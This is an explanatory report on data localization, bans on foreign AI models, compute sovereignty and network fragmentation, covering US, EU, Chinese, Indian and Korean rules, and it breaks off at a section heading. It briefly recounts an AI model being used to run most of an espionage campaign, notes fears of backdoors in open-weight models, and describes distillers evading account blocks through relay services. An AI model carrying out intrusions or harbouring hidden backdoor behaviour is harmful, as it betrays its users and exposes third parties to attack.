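# AI security fears, data localization and the fragmentation of digital networks

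## What data localization, model bans, compute sovereignty and network fragmentation are

Governments use data localization, model bans and compute sovereignty to try to control the data, software and machines that digital services depend on. Critics expect these policies to cause network fragmentation, the division of digital networks and services into parts that exchange data, software or services less freely than before. Rules on where data may be stored go back decades, while rules on AI models are only a few years old. Governments increasingly defend both by citing the dangers of AI.

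Data localization is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country, or a ban on sending it to certain countries. India's central bank requires firms to keep all payment-system data on servers in India. A model ban forbids some or all users in a country to buy, install or use a foreign AI model or tool. In February 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, from federal government devices. States can also restrict access to their own models through export controls, which require government permission before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. The best-known case is the US order of June 2026 that led the American company Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Compute sovereignty is a state's control over the chips, data centres and cloud services on which its AI runs. Japan's ¥72.5 billion subsidy programme helps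 domestic companies buy AI chips and build computing capacity at home. *The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026) takes the Indian and Japanese examples from the US government's yearly list of complaints about foreign trade barriers.

### Where data sits and who controls it

Data localization rules vary considerably in severity. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), an OECD study, sorts them into three grades. Under the mildest, a firm must keep a copy of the data at home but may also store and process it elsewhere. British companies, for example, can store their accounts abroad if they keep a copy in the UK. The middle grade requires data to stay at home, with defined exceptions. Australia treats electronic health records this way, but patients and registered healthcare providers may open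 them from overseas. The strictest grade requires local storage and either bans transfers abroad or permits them case by case. The study places China's Cybersecurity Law in this grade because operators of critical infrastructure must store "important data", a term the law leaves very broad, in China and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. More than two-thirds of the measures the study found were in the strictest grade.

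The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data leave the EU if the destination protects it adequately, or if the exporter adds safeguards such as standard contract clauses. *Geopolitical Tensions in Digital Policy* (Giardini and Bossard, 2025) calls these rules transfer conditions and counts them separately from localization. The politics of the two kinds of rule also seem to differ. *Data Sovereignty* (Balcázar, Ferracane and Weymouth, 2026) uses data on more than 150 countries and finds that those strong in digitally delivered services adopt fewer strict localization measures, especially where governments are more accountable. A transfer condition that no exporter can meet amounts to a ban, so the distinction is not always clear.

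Storing data within a country does not settle who can access it. Data sovereignty is a state's legal and practical control over data, including who can compel access to it, wherever it is stored. Singh and Sengupta (2025) stress in *Sovereign AI* that a foreign company may still manage the data that a localization rule keeps in the country. A Canadian proposal for government cloud purchases responds to this concern. It would require suppliers to keep all data in Canada and exclude any supplier subject to foreign laws that permit access without Canada's written consent. Geist explains that the target is the US CLOUD Act, under which American authorities claim legal access to data wherever it is. For ordinary business records, a state can have enough control without local storage. In 2015 Denmark stopped requiring firms to store their bookkeeping records in the country and instead required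 them to give Danish authorities access on demand.

"Digital sovereignty" is a looser phrase, and it causes confusion because people who endorse it can want opposite laws. IAPP's *Global push for 'digital sovereignty' risks complicating global data flows, innovation* (2026) describes meanings ranging from a clean break with American technology companies to free data flows with better privacy protection.

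### The layers at which networks divide

Engineers usually describe the internet as four layers: physical links, the addressing and routing of data packets, transport, and applications. *Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016), a World Economic Forum paper, adds a fifth layer for content and transactions. These layers don't include AI models or chips, so a rougher list is more useful for the policies discussed here: cables and routing, data, applications, models, and chips.

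A government can divide a network at the level of cables and routing by requiring traffic between domestic users to stay on domestic lines, or by sending all foreign traffic through a few gateways it can close. Some governments also shut off internet service. *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) catalogues the rules of 146 economies and reports that 48 restricted the availability of the internet at some point in 2023. Localization divides networks at the data layer, and blocking divides them at the application layer. That year, 54 of the same economies blocked some commercial web content, most often social media, news and the virtual private networks (VPNs) that people use to get around blocks.

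Access to AI models can fragment in two ways, depending on how they are supplied. A hosted model runs on its supplier's servers, so users must send their data there, and either the supplier or a government can interrupt the connection. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its use can be banned, but its maker cannot easily take back downloaded copies. Few countries produce many models of either kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 1,618 publicly documented models from the United States by the end of 2025 and 849 from China, compared with 21 from South Asia and 2 from Latin America and the Caribbean. These totals include many minor models and miss some regional ones.

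Chips are even scarcer. Singh and Sengupta point out that US firms design most of the advanced ones and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. A country that builds a national data centre has therefore usually replaced its dependence on foreign data centres with dependence on foreign chips. Even so, Stanford HAI found that the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. The Middle East and North Africa had 3 in 2025.

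A country can therefore restrict one layer and leave another open. It may store every medical record within its borders but use an American model, running on chips made in Taiwan, to process them.

### Fragmentation or alignment?

People have disputed for a decade whether any of this should be called "fragmentation". Because the word was being used for quite different problems, Drake and colleagues proposed three categories. Technical fragmentation means conditions in the underlying infrastructure that stop systems from exchanging packets or working consistently everywhere, such as the slow changeover between two incompatible versions of internet addresses. Governmental fragmentation means state policies that limit or block what people can publish, share or look up online, and Drake and colleagues count localization among these policies. Commercial fragmentation has the same effects but comes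 from business practices, such as showing a film only to viewers in certain countries. Technical fragmentation is mostly fragmentation "of" the internet, while the other two are mostly fragmentation "on" it, although governments sometimes interfere with the infrastructure to control content.

They do not assume that fragmentation is bad. A firewall fragments the network, and few people would want to do without one. They suggest asking, for each case, whether it already exists or is only a threat, whether anyone intended it, how deep it goes, and whether it does more good than harm.

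The political scientist Milton Mueller argues in *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, written to accompany his 2017 book on the subject, that "fragmentation" is the wrong word for most of what states do. The internet has always been a federation of self-governing networks, each of which decides whom it connects to and what traffic it accepts, so in that sense it was fragmented from the start. A shared internet protocol holds these networks together. Mueller argues that every attempt to replace it, including those of Iran, Russia and China, has failed because being able to reach everyone else is so valuable. He would call what states do "alignment", because they are trying to make a global network fit their territorial jurisdictions. They filter content to match local law, keep data and routing inside the border, and steer buyers towards local suppliers. He thinks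 this destroys much of the value of a global network, and he sees the pressure coming from Germany, Australia and the United States as much as from authoritarian states.

The two accounts disagree less than it first appears, since both list localization and national routing. They differ on how reassuring an intact protocol is. Mueller is confident because a network that leaves the common standard loses contact with everyone. This reasoning is sound for cables and addresses but does not carry over well to models and chips. A user whose packets reach a server in California still can't use the service if the company there has closed the account. A state that bans a foreign model loses that model but stays connected to the rest of the world, so it mostly avoids the penalty that protects the protocol.

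AI also produces cases that don't fit neatly into the 2016 categories, which sort cases by who acts. One example is an access cut-off, in which the supplier of a foreign service, or the supplier's government, withdraws it, often through what is called a "kill switch". Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026 because of a government order, so the fragmentation was commercial in form but governmental in cause.

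### Three fears

The arguments for the four policies draw on three fears about AI, which call for different remedies.

One fear is that AI makes intrusion cheaper and faster. AI-enabled intrusion means breaking into computer systems with AI doing a substantial part of the work, such as finding flaws or running the attack. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that evidence of AI use in real attacks has grown, and that AI companies' own security analyses point to state-associated groups among the users. The case governments remember dates from November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to run most of an espionage campaign, with people stepping in only at a few decisions. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used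 software, including some that human reviewers had missed for years. The company held the model back from general release but gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

Both accounts came from the company that made the model, which knows the most about the matter but also has a product to sell. Still, they changed what governments had to consider, because the tool in the espionage case was an American product used by a foreign state. The fear of intrusion therefore supports both guarding data more closely and keeping the most capable models away from foreigners.

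Model bans respond to another fear, that a foreign model will leak data or misbehave. A hosted model exposes data in normal use, because the user sends it to a company that answers to another government. An open-weight model running on the user's own machines sends nothing back by itself, but it might contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that serves someone other than the user. Bans often treat the two kinds of model alike.

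The last fear is that someone can force a foreign supplier to stop providing service, and the main remedy proposed is compute sovereignty. Stanford HAI lists continued access despite export controls, geopolitical disputes or broken supply chains among the usual reasons for building domestic computing capacity. Singh and Sengupta add smaller, easily overlooked dependencies, such as a public service that calls a foreign company's speech-recognition or translation software every time a citizen uses it.

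These fears reinforce one another across borders. When one state withholds its models because it fears intrusion, every other state that relied on them has new reason to fear being cut off.

### How many localization measures there are, and when they came

The most recent worldwide count is Stanford HAI's, which runs through 2024. Its regional figures add up to 321 measures: 77 in East Asia and the Pacific, 71 in sub-Saharan Africa, 66 in Europe and Central Asia, 44 in the Middle East and North Africa, 36 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 24 in South Asia and 3 in North America. That total is broad because it includes conditions on data transfers like those in the GDPR. The 2023 edition of the underlying data, by Ferracane and colleagues, lists 106 requirements to process data locally, 44 to store a copy, 18 to use or build local infrastructure, and 141 conditional regimes. This suggests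 that a little over half of the wider total is localization proper. An earlier series from ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that campaigns against localization, has the advantage of covering two dates.

| Count | What it includes | As of | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Localization barriers | 2017 | 67, in 35 countries |
| ITIF | Localization barriers | 2021 | 144, in 62 countries |
| Del Giovane and colleagues | Explicit storage or processing requirements | Early 2023 | 96, in 40 countries |
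| Ferracane and colleagues | Local processing, storage and infrastructure requirements | 2023 | 168 |
| Ferracane and colleagues | The same, plus transfer conditions | 2023 | 309 |
| Stanford HAI | Localization and transfer conditions | 2024 | 321 |
| Giardini and Bossard | Policy developments, including drafts, guidelines and enforcement | April 2025 | 81, of which 64 adopted or in force |

The totals are not comparable with one another, so treating them as a series would show a false trend. But the sources roughly agree on timing. ITIF's figure more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. About half of the measures that Del Giovane and colleagues found date from after 2015. Stanford HAI dates the start of the steepest rise to around 2016 and connects it with the GDPR and the countries that copied it, which suggests that privacy law explains a good part of the increase.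 Governments had adopted all 321 measures in the latest count before Anthropic described the espionage campaign, and more than a year before Mythos Preview.

It is harder to say what has happened since, because no comparable count covers 2025 and 2026. Geist found that references to cloud services and data localization in the US trade-barriers report rose by roughly half between the 2025 and 2026 editions, and that the term "sovereign cloud" appeared for the first time. The increase reflects US complaints at least as much as foreign lawmaking. Of the five countries with entirely new sections (Canada, Japan, Bolivia, Colombia and South Korea), only Japan was included because of a programme specifically for AI.

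## The case for keeping data at home

Governments that restrict data exports because of AI argue in three steps. First, AI lets a foreign intelligence service extract secrets from data collections once too large to search. Second, whatever people type into a hosted model falls under the law of the country where the supplier processes it. Third, personal data helps rival countries train their models. Legal texts support each step, some much more strongly than others. The texts also differ on whether to guard against a few named adversaries or all foreigners.

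### Secrets in bulk data

In *Executive Order 14117*, US President Biden (2024) expanded an existing national emergency to cover efforts by certain "countries of concern" to obtain Americans' sensitive personal data. He warned that these countries could use AI to find targets for espionage or blackmail by "recognizing patterns across multiple unrelated datasets". For example, phone locations and card payments might together reveal that someone works for the government, even though neither may do so alone. Biden also distrusted anonymized health records, because someone with enough other data can increasingly work out whose records they are.

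The rule that carries out the order, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), cites investigations by journalists as evidence. One team obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker, all lawfully collected through the advertising identifiers on people's phones. The journalists used them to build movement profiles of tens of thousands of national security and military officials and identify where they lived and worked. The magazine WIRED bought similar data on phones in Germany from an American broker and found 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons.

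This is strong evidence that bulk data can be used to uncover secrets, but weaker evidence about AI, since reporters did it with data they had bought. AI presumably lets an intelligence service do the same to far more people at lower cost. In 2020 the US National Intelligence Council expected China to do this, but that was a forecast, not an observed case.

The reasoning also has a gap. According to Legal Newsline's *Justice Department sets up program to protect data from foreign threats*, an official asked at the programme's launch why an adversary would bother with complicated intrusions when it could buy the data or force a company under its jurisdiction to hand it over. The programme closes those legal routes and leaves theft to other laws. It therefore helps most while data is harder to steal than to buy, and AI is narrowing that difference by making intrusion easier.

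### How the American rule works

The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and its last requirements on 6 October. It names six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", chiefly companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by those countries or their residents, and people who live there or work abroad for such companies. Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person, so a Russian citizen living in the EU is normally outside the rule, and a Chinese citizen living in the United States has the same duties as any American.

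Most data comes under the rule only in bulk, and the threshold depends on how sensitive the data is.

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as data on proteins or RNA | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Locations precise to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
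| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

Companies must add up everything they share with the same foreign party over 12 months, including data that is encrypted or has had names removed. Two kinds of government-related data have no minimum: precise locations inside listed sensitive areas, and personal data that a seller markets as belonging to current or recent government staff.

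The rule prohibits some transactions and restricts others. Americans may not sell or license covered data to a covered person. They also may not hire a covered person, or take one on as a supplier or investor, if that gives the person access to bulk genomic or similar biological data. For other kinds of data, such jobs, supply contracts and investments may go ahead if the American party meets security requirements from the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs a written compliance programme, pays for an independent audit every year and keeps records for ten years. Ordinary financial services and work under a federal grant or contract are exempt.

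The Department of Justice describes all this as "effectively export controls" on its programme page, *Data Security*. Biden had ruled out any general duty to store data or locate computers in the United States, and he presented the order as compatible with open data flows. The rule is still a form of data localization, though much narrower than a duty to keep the data at home.

Civil penalties for breaking the rule reach $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) calls enforcement active, but the cases it describes are private lawsuits. The plaintiffs rely on an American wiretapping law that allows a company to intercept messages with one party's consent, unless it does so to commit a crime or civil wrong. They argue that sending the data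 to firms linked to a country of concern is such a wrong. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois let one of these suits, against the advertising company Index Exchange, go forward.

### The law where the server stands

A company must obey the government of the country it operates in, whatever it has promised its foreign users. Biden's order cites countries whose security laws require companies to give intelligence services access to data without sufficient safeguards. This is a direct problem for hosted models, because people type things into them that they would never publish.

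Regulators in Europe and Asia had to rule on DeepSeek's chatbot. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent the company questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

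Most of the breaches in that order are failures of paperwork and disclosure. DeepSeek published its privacy policy only in English, gave no clear legal basis for each use of data and had no representative in the EU. The Garante dealt with storage in China in one paragraph, as a breach of the GDPR's article on security. It did not cite the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad or identify any Chinese law as a concern. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to the transfers in June 2025, when she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She said that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was protected in China to a level equivalent to the EU's, and that Chinese authorities had extensive rights of access to it.

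South Korea examined the same app and let it return. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) found that DeepSeek had sent users' data without their consent to Volcano Engine, a cloud platform in Beijing, as reported in AFP's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent* (2025). The data included the text of prompts. Volcano Engine is affiliated with ByteDance, which owns TikTok. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers to improve security and the user interface, but the commission saw no need to send whole prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

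The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the transferred prompts, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) does not list storing data in South Korea among the recommendations. DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended new downloads in February. It accepted some of the recommendations, issued a privacy policy in Korean and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* records that the commission issued a finding on the suspension and the corrections that November.

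Korea's remedy of consent and a better privacy notice tells users where their prompts go, but it does not change who can demand them. It therefore does little if the danger is that Beijing can compel a company in China to hand over data. Governments that banned DeepSeek from official devices addressed that danger more directly. The same reasoning applies to any foreign supplier, including an American one, and appears in European debates about where public bodies may host their cloud data.

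### Data that trains models

Biden also argued in his order that countries of concern could use bulk data to "fuel the creation and refinement of AI" and then use the improved AI to exploit the data further. The Department of Justice gives the example of a self-driving car company that records the precise movements of its cars in the United States. The company would break the rule if it sold or licensed those records to its parent company in a country of concern to help develop AI.

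In another of the department's examples, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The chatbot can reproduce patients' records with the right prompt. The department treats the parent's subscription as a sale of the data, since the subsidiary knew or should have known what the chatbot could disclose. An American developer may therefore need to find out what personal data its model can reproduce before selling access to certain customers.

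South Korea has acted on this idea. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company, sent the personal data of all its users to the Chinese company Alipay three times without their consent, the PIPC found. Alipay used such data to score customers' risk of having insufficient funds. The commission ordered Alipay to destroy the AI models that contained the transferred data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Geopolitical fragmentation, the AI race, and global data flows*. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* explains that the commission issued the order because the transfer itself was illegal, so a company that mishandles a data export can lose the model as well as pay a fine.

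Still, a payment-risk score falls well short of a strategic advantage. Personal records probably matter most for specialized systems, such as those that analyse genomes, drive cars or judge credit. They matter less for general chatbots, whose developers can draw on enormous amounts of public text, and the American rule exempts most lawfully public data. DeepSeek is a partial exception, because what its users type can become training material. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the company gave South Koreans no way to refuse this until 17 March 2025.

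Keeping data at home also has a drawback for a country's own developers. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the best AI systems need data from other countries. If many countries restrict their data, each one's developers lose access to the others' data.

### China and India

China adopted data localization in 2017, long before most governments worried about chatbots, and its rules apply to transfers to any foreign destination. That year's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" in China and to undergo a security assessment before sending either abroad. Two laws passed in 2021, on data security and personal information, extended controls on data exports to many other companies.

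The government has since loosened the controls considerably. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, most companies can export the ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people a year without any of the three formal procedures. For 100,000 to a million people, they need either a standard contract with the recipient or a certificate, and above that they must pass a security assessment. To export sensitive data, which includes health records, a company needs a contract or certificate even for one person, and an assessment for 10,000 or more. The rules also exempt some routine transfers entirely, such as the details needed to book a hotel abroad. In November 2024 China announced an initiative for international cooperation on data flows, though the Future of Privacy Forum found it unclear what this would mean in practice.

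The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, keeps the duty to store data in China and raises the maximum fines. It also adds an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power and to monitoring risks more closely. China has made ordinary commercial data exports easier but can still stop those it considers important.

India's data protection law provides for both restrictions on transfers to particular countries and requirements to keep data at home. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows transfers to any country that the government has not restricted. The Act's November 2025 rules also let the government order large data-handling companies to keep specified personal data in India. Under the rules, both powers take effect in May 2027. The central bank's older requirement to keep payment data in India makes no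 distinction between friendly and hostile countries.

### A hospital sends patient notes abroad

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model hosted in another country to summarize its patients' notes. What the law allows depends on where the hospital is, who runs the model, how many patients are involved and what the notes contain.

If the hospital is American and the supplier is Chinese, the contract becomes a restricted transaction once it exposes the health data of more than 10,000 patients within 12 months. The Department of Justice gives nearly the same example, a medical facility that hires a company from a country of concern for IT services involving access to patient records. The hospital may sign the contract if it meets the CISA requirements. But Anderson and colleagues describe those requirements as safeguards to keep covered persons from accessing the data, and a model has to read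 a note to summarize it, so the hospital would probably struggle to comply. Removing patients' names would not take the notes outside the rule, but the health-data threshold would not apply if the hospital sent notes on 10,000 patients or fewer within 12 months.

If the notes include genomic data, such as genetic test results, on more than 100 patients, the rule prohibits the contract however good the security is. Yet the hospital could lawfully give the same data to the same kind of foreign company as part of research funded by a federal grant. It could also download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own machines, because no patient data would reach China.

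None of these limits would apply to a French supplier of an ordinary summarizing service, although American health privacy law still would. If the hospital instead sold the notes in bulk to the French company as training data, the hospital would need a contract barring resale to covered persons. It would also have to report any known or suspected breach of that contract within 14 days.

The GDPR protects even a single patient's note, so an Italian hospital has no volume threshold to rely on. It can use a supplier in Japan, South Korea or the UK without extra transfer safeguards, because the EU has formally accepted those countries' data protection as adequate, but it still needs proper security and a legal ground for processing health data. For most other countries it needs the extra safeguards too, and the Garante's order bars DeepSeek's hosted service from processing its patients' data.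 If the hospital makes the notes truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies, a freedom the American hospital lacks. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU has also added localization requirements for some health data in its European Health Data Space Regulation.

The rules for a Chinese hospital depend more on how many patients' notes it sends abroad than on where it sends them. It would generally need the patients' separate consent and a standard contract or certificate if there were fewer than 10,000 patients, and a security assessment if there were more. If the authorities had classed the notes as important data, it would need the assessment for any number of patients. Once the 2023 act fully applies, an Indian hospital could use a supplier in any country that the government had not restricted, unless the hospital was large enough to receive an order to keep the notes in India.

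### Named adversaries or all foreigners

The American rule focuses on six countries, so it places little burden on companies dealing with France or Japan, but this also makes it easier to get around. In an example from the Department of Justice, an American company stores customers' DNA data with a foreign cloud provider outside the six countries, and the provider then hires database managers who live in one of them. Neither the storage contract nor the hiring breaks the rule, unless the American company set up the arrangement to evade it. So the American hospital could lawfully send its notes to a French supplier whose engineers read them in Shanghai.

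A rule that covers all foreign destinations closes more of these indirect routes, and it lets a government avoid publicly naming its enemies. It also burdens transfers that pose no threat. The GDPR reduces that burden by approving some countries in advance, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the approval process is slow and opaque and that many countries struggle to meet the standard. Strict local storage rules, such as India's for payment data, make no exception for approved countries. They shut out trusted foreign suppliers along with hostile ones, and security companies argue that they can also weaken defence against intruders.

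## The case for keeping foreign models out

An American hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines breaks no rule on data exports, but a ban on the model could still stop it. People who favour such bans distrust the software as well as the place where the data goes. In Washington and Beijing they make much the same argument, that a company answerable to a rival government may have to follow its orders, so that government could use the company's AI for its own purposes. But the two governments have mostly applied this argument to different kinds of product.

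### A service, a file or a tool

In early 2025, Taiwan, Australia and the US states of Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's hosted service on official devices. Blocking the app and the website keeps officials' prompts from reaching a company in China.

Downloaded weights send no data to their developer, so a security case for banning them has to rest on a problem in the model itself, such as a bias, weakness or backdoor left by training. The Czech cybersecurity agency's July 2025 warning against DeepSeek's products exempted open-source models that run locally without contacting the company's servers. American cloud companies also host Chinese open-weight models, so customers can use them over the internet without sending data to China.

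An AI agent uses a model to choose actions and then carries them out for the user, often on the user's own computer. Depending on its permissions, it may read files, run commands and send messages, so it can do far more damage than a chatbot. Its maker can also change it quickly with an update, so an inspector who approves one version knows little about the next. Downloaded model weights, by contrast, stay the same.

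American lawmakers tend to ban everything that a given company has developed, whether hosted or downloaded. China's best-known restrictions of 2026 concern agents.

### The American argument from Huawei

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the fullest American case on 20 November, in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report begins with the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that their equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The report describes the same pattern with DJI's drones, which police forces, farmers and power companies were using widely by the time the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. LawAI likens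 the DeepSeek ban in the defence act for 2026 to the Huawei ban in the act for 2019.

The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove than radios or drones, because a developer can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products whose buyers may never learn where the model came from. The model still carries the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of those who trained it. The chairmen also fear dependence on Chinese models. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidized computing help Chinese developers charge prices that American developers struggle to match. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

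The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A phone network relies on its supplier for repairs and updates as long as it runs, but a company that has downloaded a model can keep using its copy whatever Beijing decides. The company would lose access to later versions, which matters because models go out of date so quickly, but nobody could switch off its product. The argument about hidden origins is stronger, because a company that doesn't know it is using a Chinese model can't decide whether to accept the risk.

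*House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) acknowledges that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The November report found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. A ban would therefore leave many companies with a worse or more expensive product, at least until someone builds the American alternative that the committees recommend.

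### Distillation

The committees also object to Chinese companies' use of distillation to make their models. In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of requests to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. AI companies routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is only over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

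The most detailed official accusation comes from a September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through a grey market of relay services called "transfer stations", and their systems automatically switched routes when an American company blocked one.

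The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy, and believe that the Chinese government likely knew about it. But the government could have known about the practice without directing it, so the advisory gives only modest support to the idea that the models are instruments of the state. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, but it doesn't undermine the general accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had made independently.

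Chinese officials and companies reject the charge. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied it, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the accusations as preparation for export controls and sanctions aimed more directly at models and algorithms.

Even if the accusation is true, the resulting models are not necessarily unsafe to use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, linked the two issues in an April 2026 memo, arguing that distillation can strip away the guardrails that keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is plausible, since a developer who copies a model's programming skill need not copy its refusals.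 But developers can later train a distilled model to refuse harmful requests, and models built without distillation can also lack that training. The remaining objection is commercial, since every customer of a distilled model rewards a company that took a competitor's work.

A ban on using Chinese models would do little to stop distillation, which happens on American companies' servers. The agencies therefore advised those companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic introduced its own defences in October. It banned tens of thousands of accounts and stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which was a way to draw out the model's reasoning. The company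 estimated that these and other measures had reduced the amount of reasoning text distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that such defences make government intervention less urgent.

### What Congress has enacted

The federal law in force is much narrower than the arguments for it. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal from the department's systems of all AI developed by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or companies linked to High Flyer. Contractors may not use that AI on defence contracts but may use it for other work. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, certain military operations and "mission critical functions".

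Summaries often make the section sound broader than it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a prohibition on AI systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, only requires the Secretary to "consider" guidance against other developers from those countries whose AI he judges a security risk. Another section of the act directs the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to the legislative tracker Legis1.

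Two proposals from 2026 would extend these bans considerably. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would replace the Secretary's discretion with a duty. Zhou reports that section 1651 would require the Department of Defense to prohibit buying, deploying or using models associated with ten companies. Five of them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu) also appear in the September advisory, which names only one other company, StepFun. The remaining five are Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi, Huawei and 01.ai.

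Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) on 1 October 2026. It would bar the federal government from using or buying AI models developed by "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to issue the rules. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025, proposed a similar ban, with a public list of barred models that the government would update every 180 days. One of its sponsors, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said Chinese systems "shouldn't be entrusted with government data", as reported in The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over 'threat'* (2025).

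| Measure | Who must comply | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | Department of Defense, and contractors working on its contracts | AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer; other developers at the Secretary's discretion | Law |
| Defence act for 2026, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek | Law |
| Senate defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | Department of Defense | Models from ten Chinese companies, and derivative models | Not law in mid-October 2026 |
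| China FIREWALL Act | All federal agencies | Models from "foreign entities of concern", and software that relies on them | Not law in mid-October 2026 |

When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two chambers' texts on 15 October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. Both chambers must agree on one text before section 1651 can become law.

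No federal law stops private companies from using Chinese open-weight models in their ordinary business, and the US government has chosen not to put DeepSeek on its trade blacklist.

### American software built on Chinese weights

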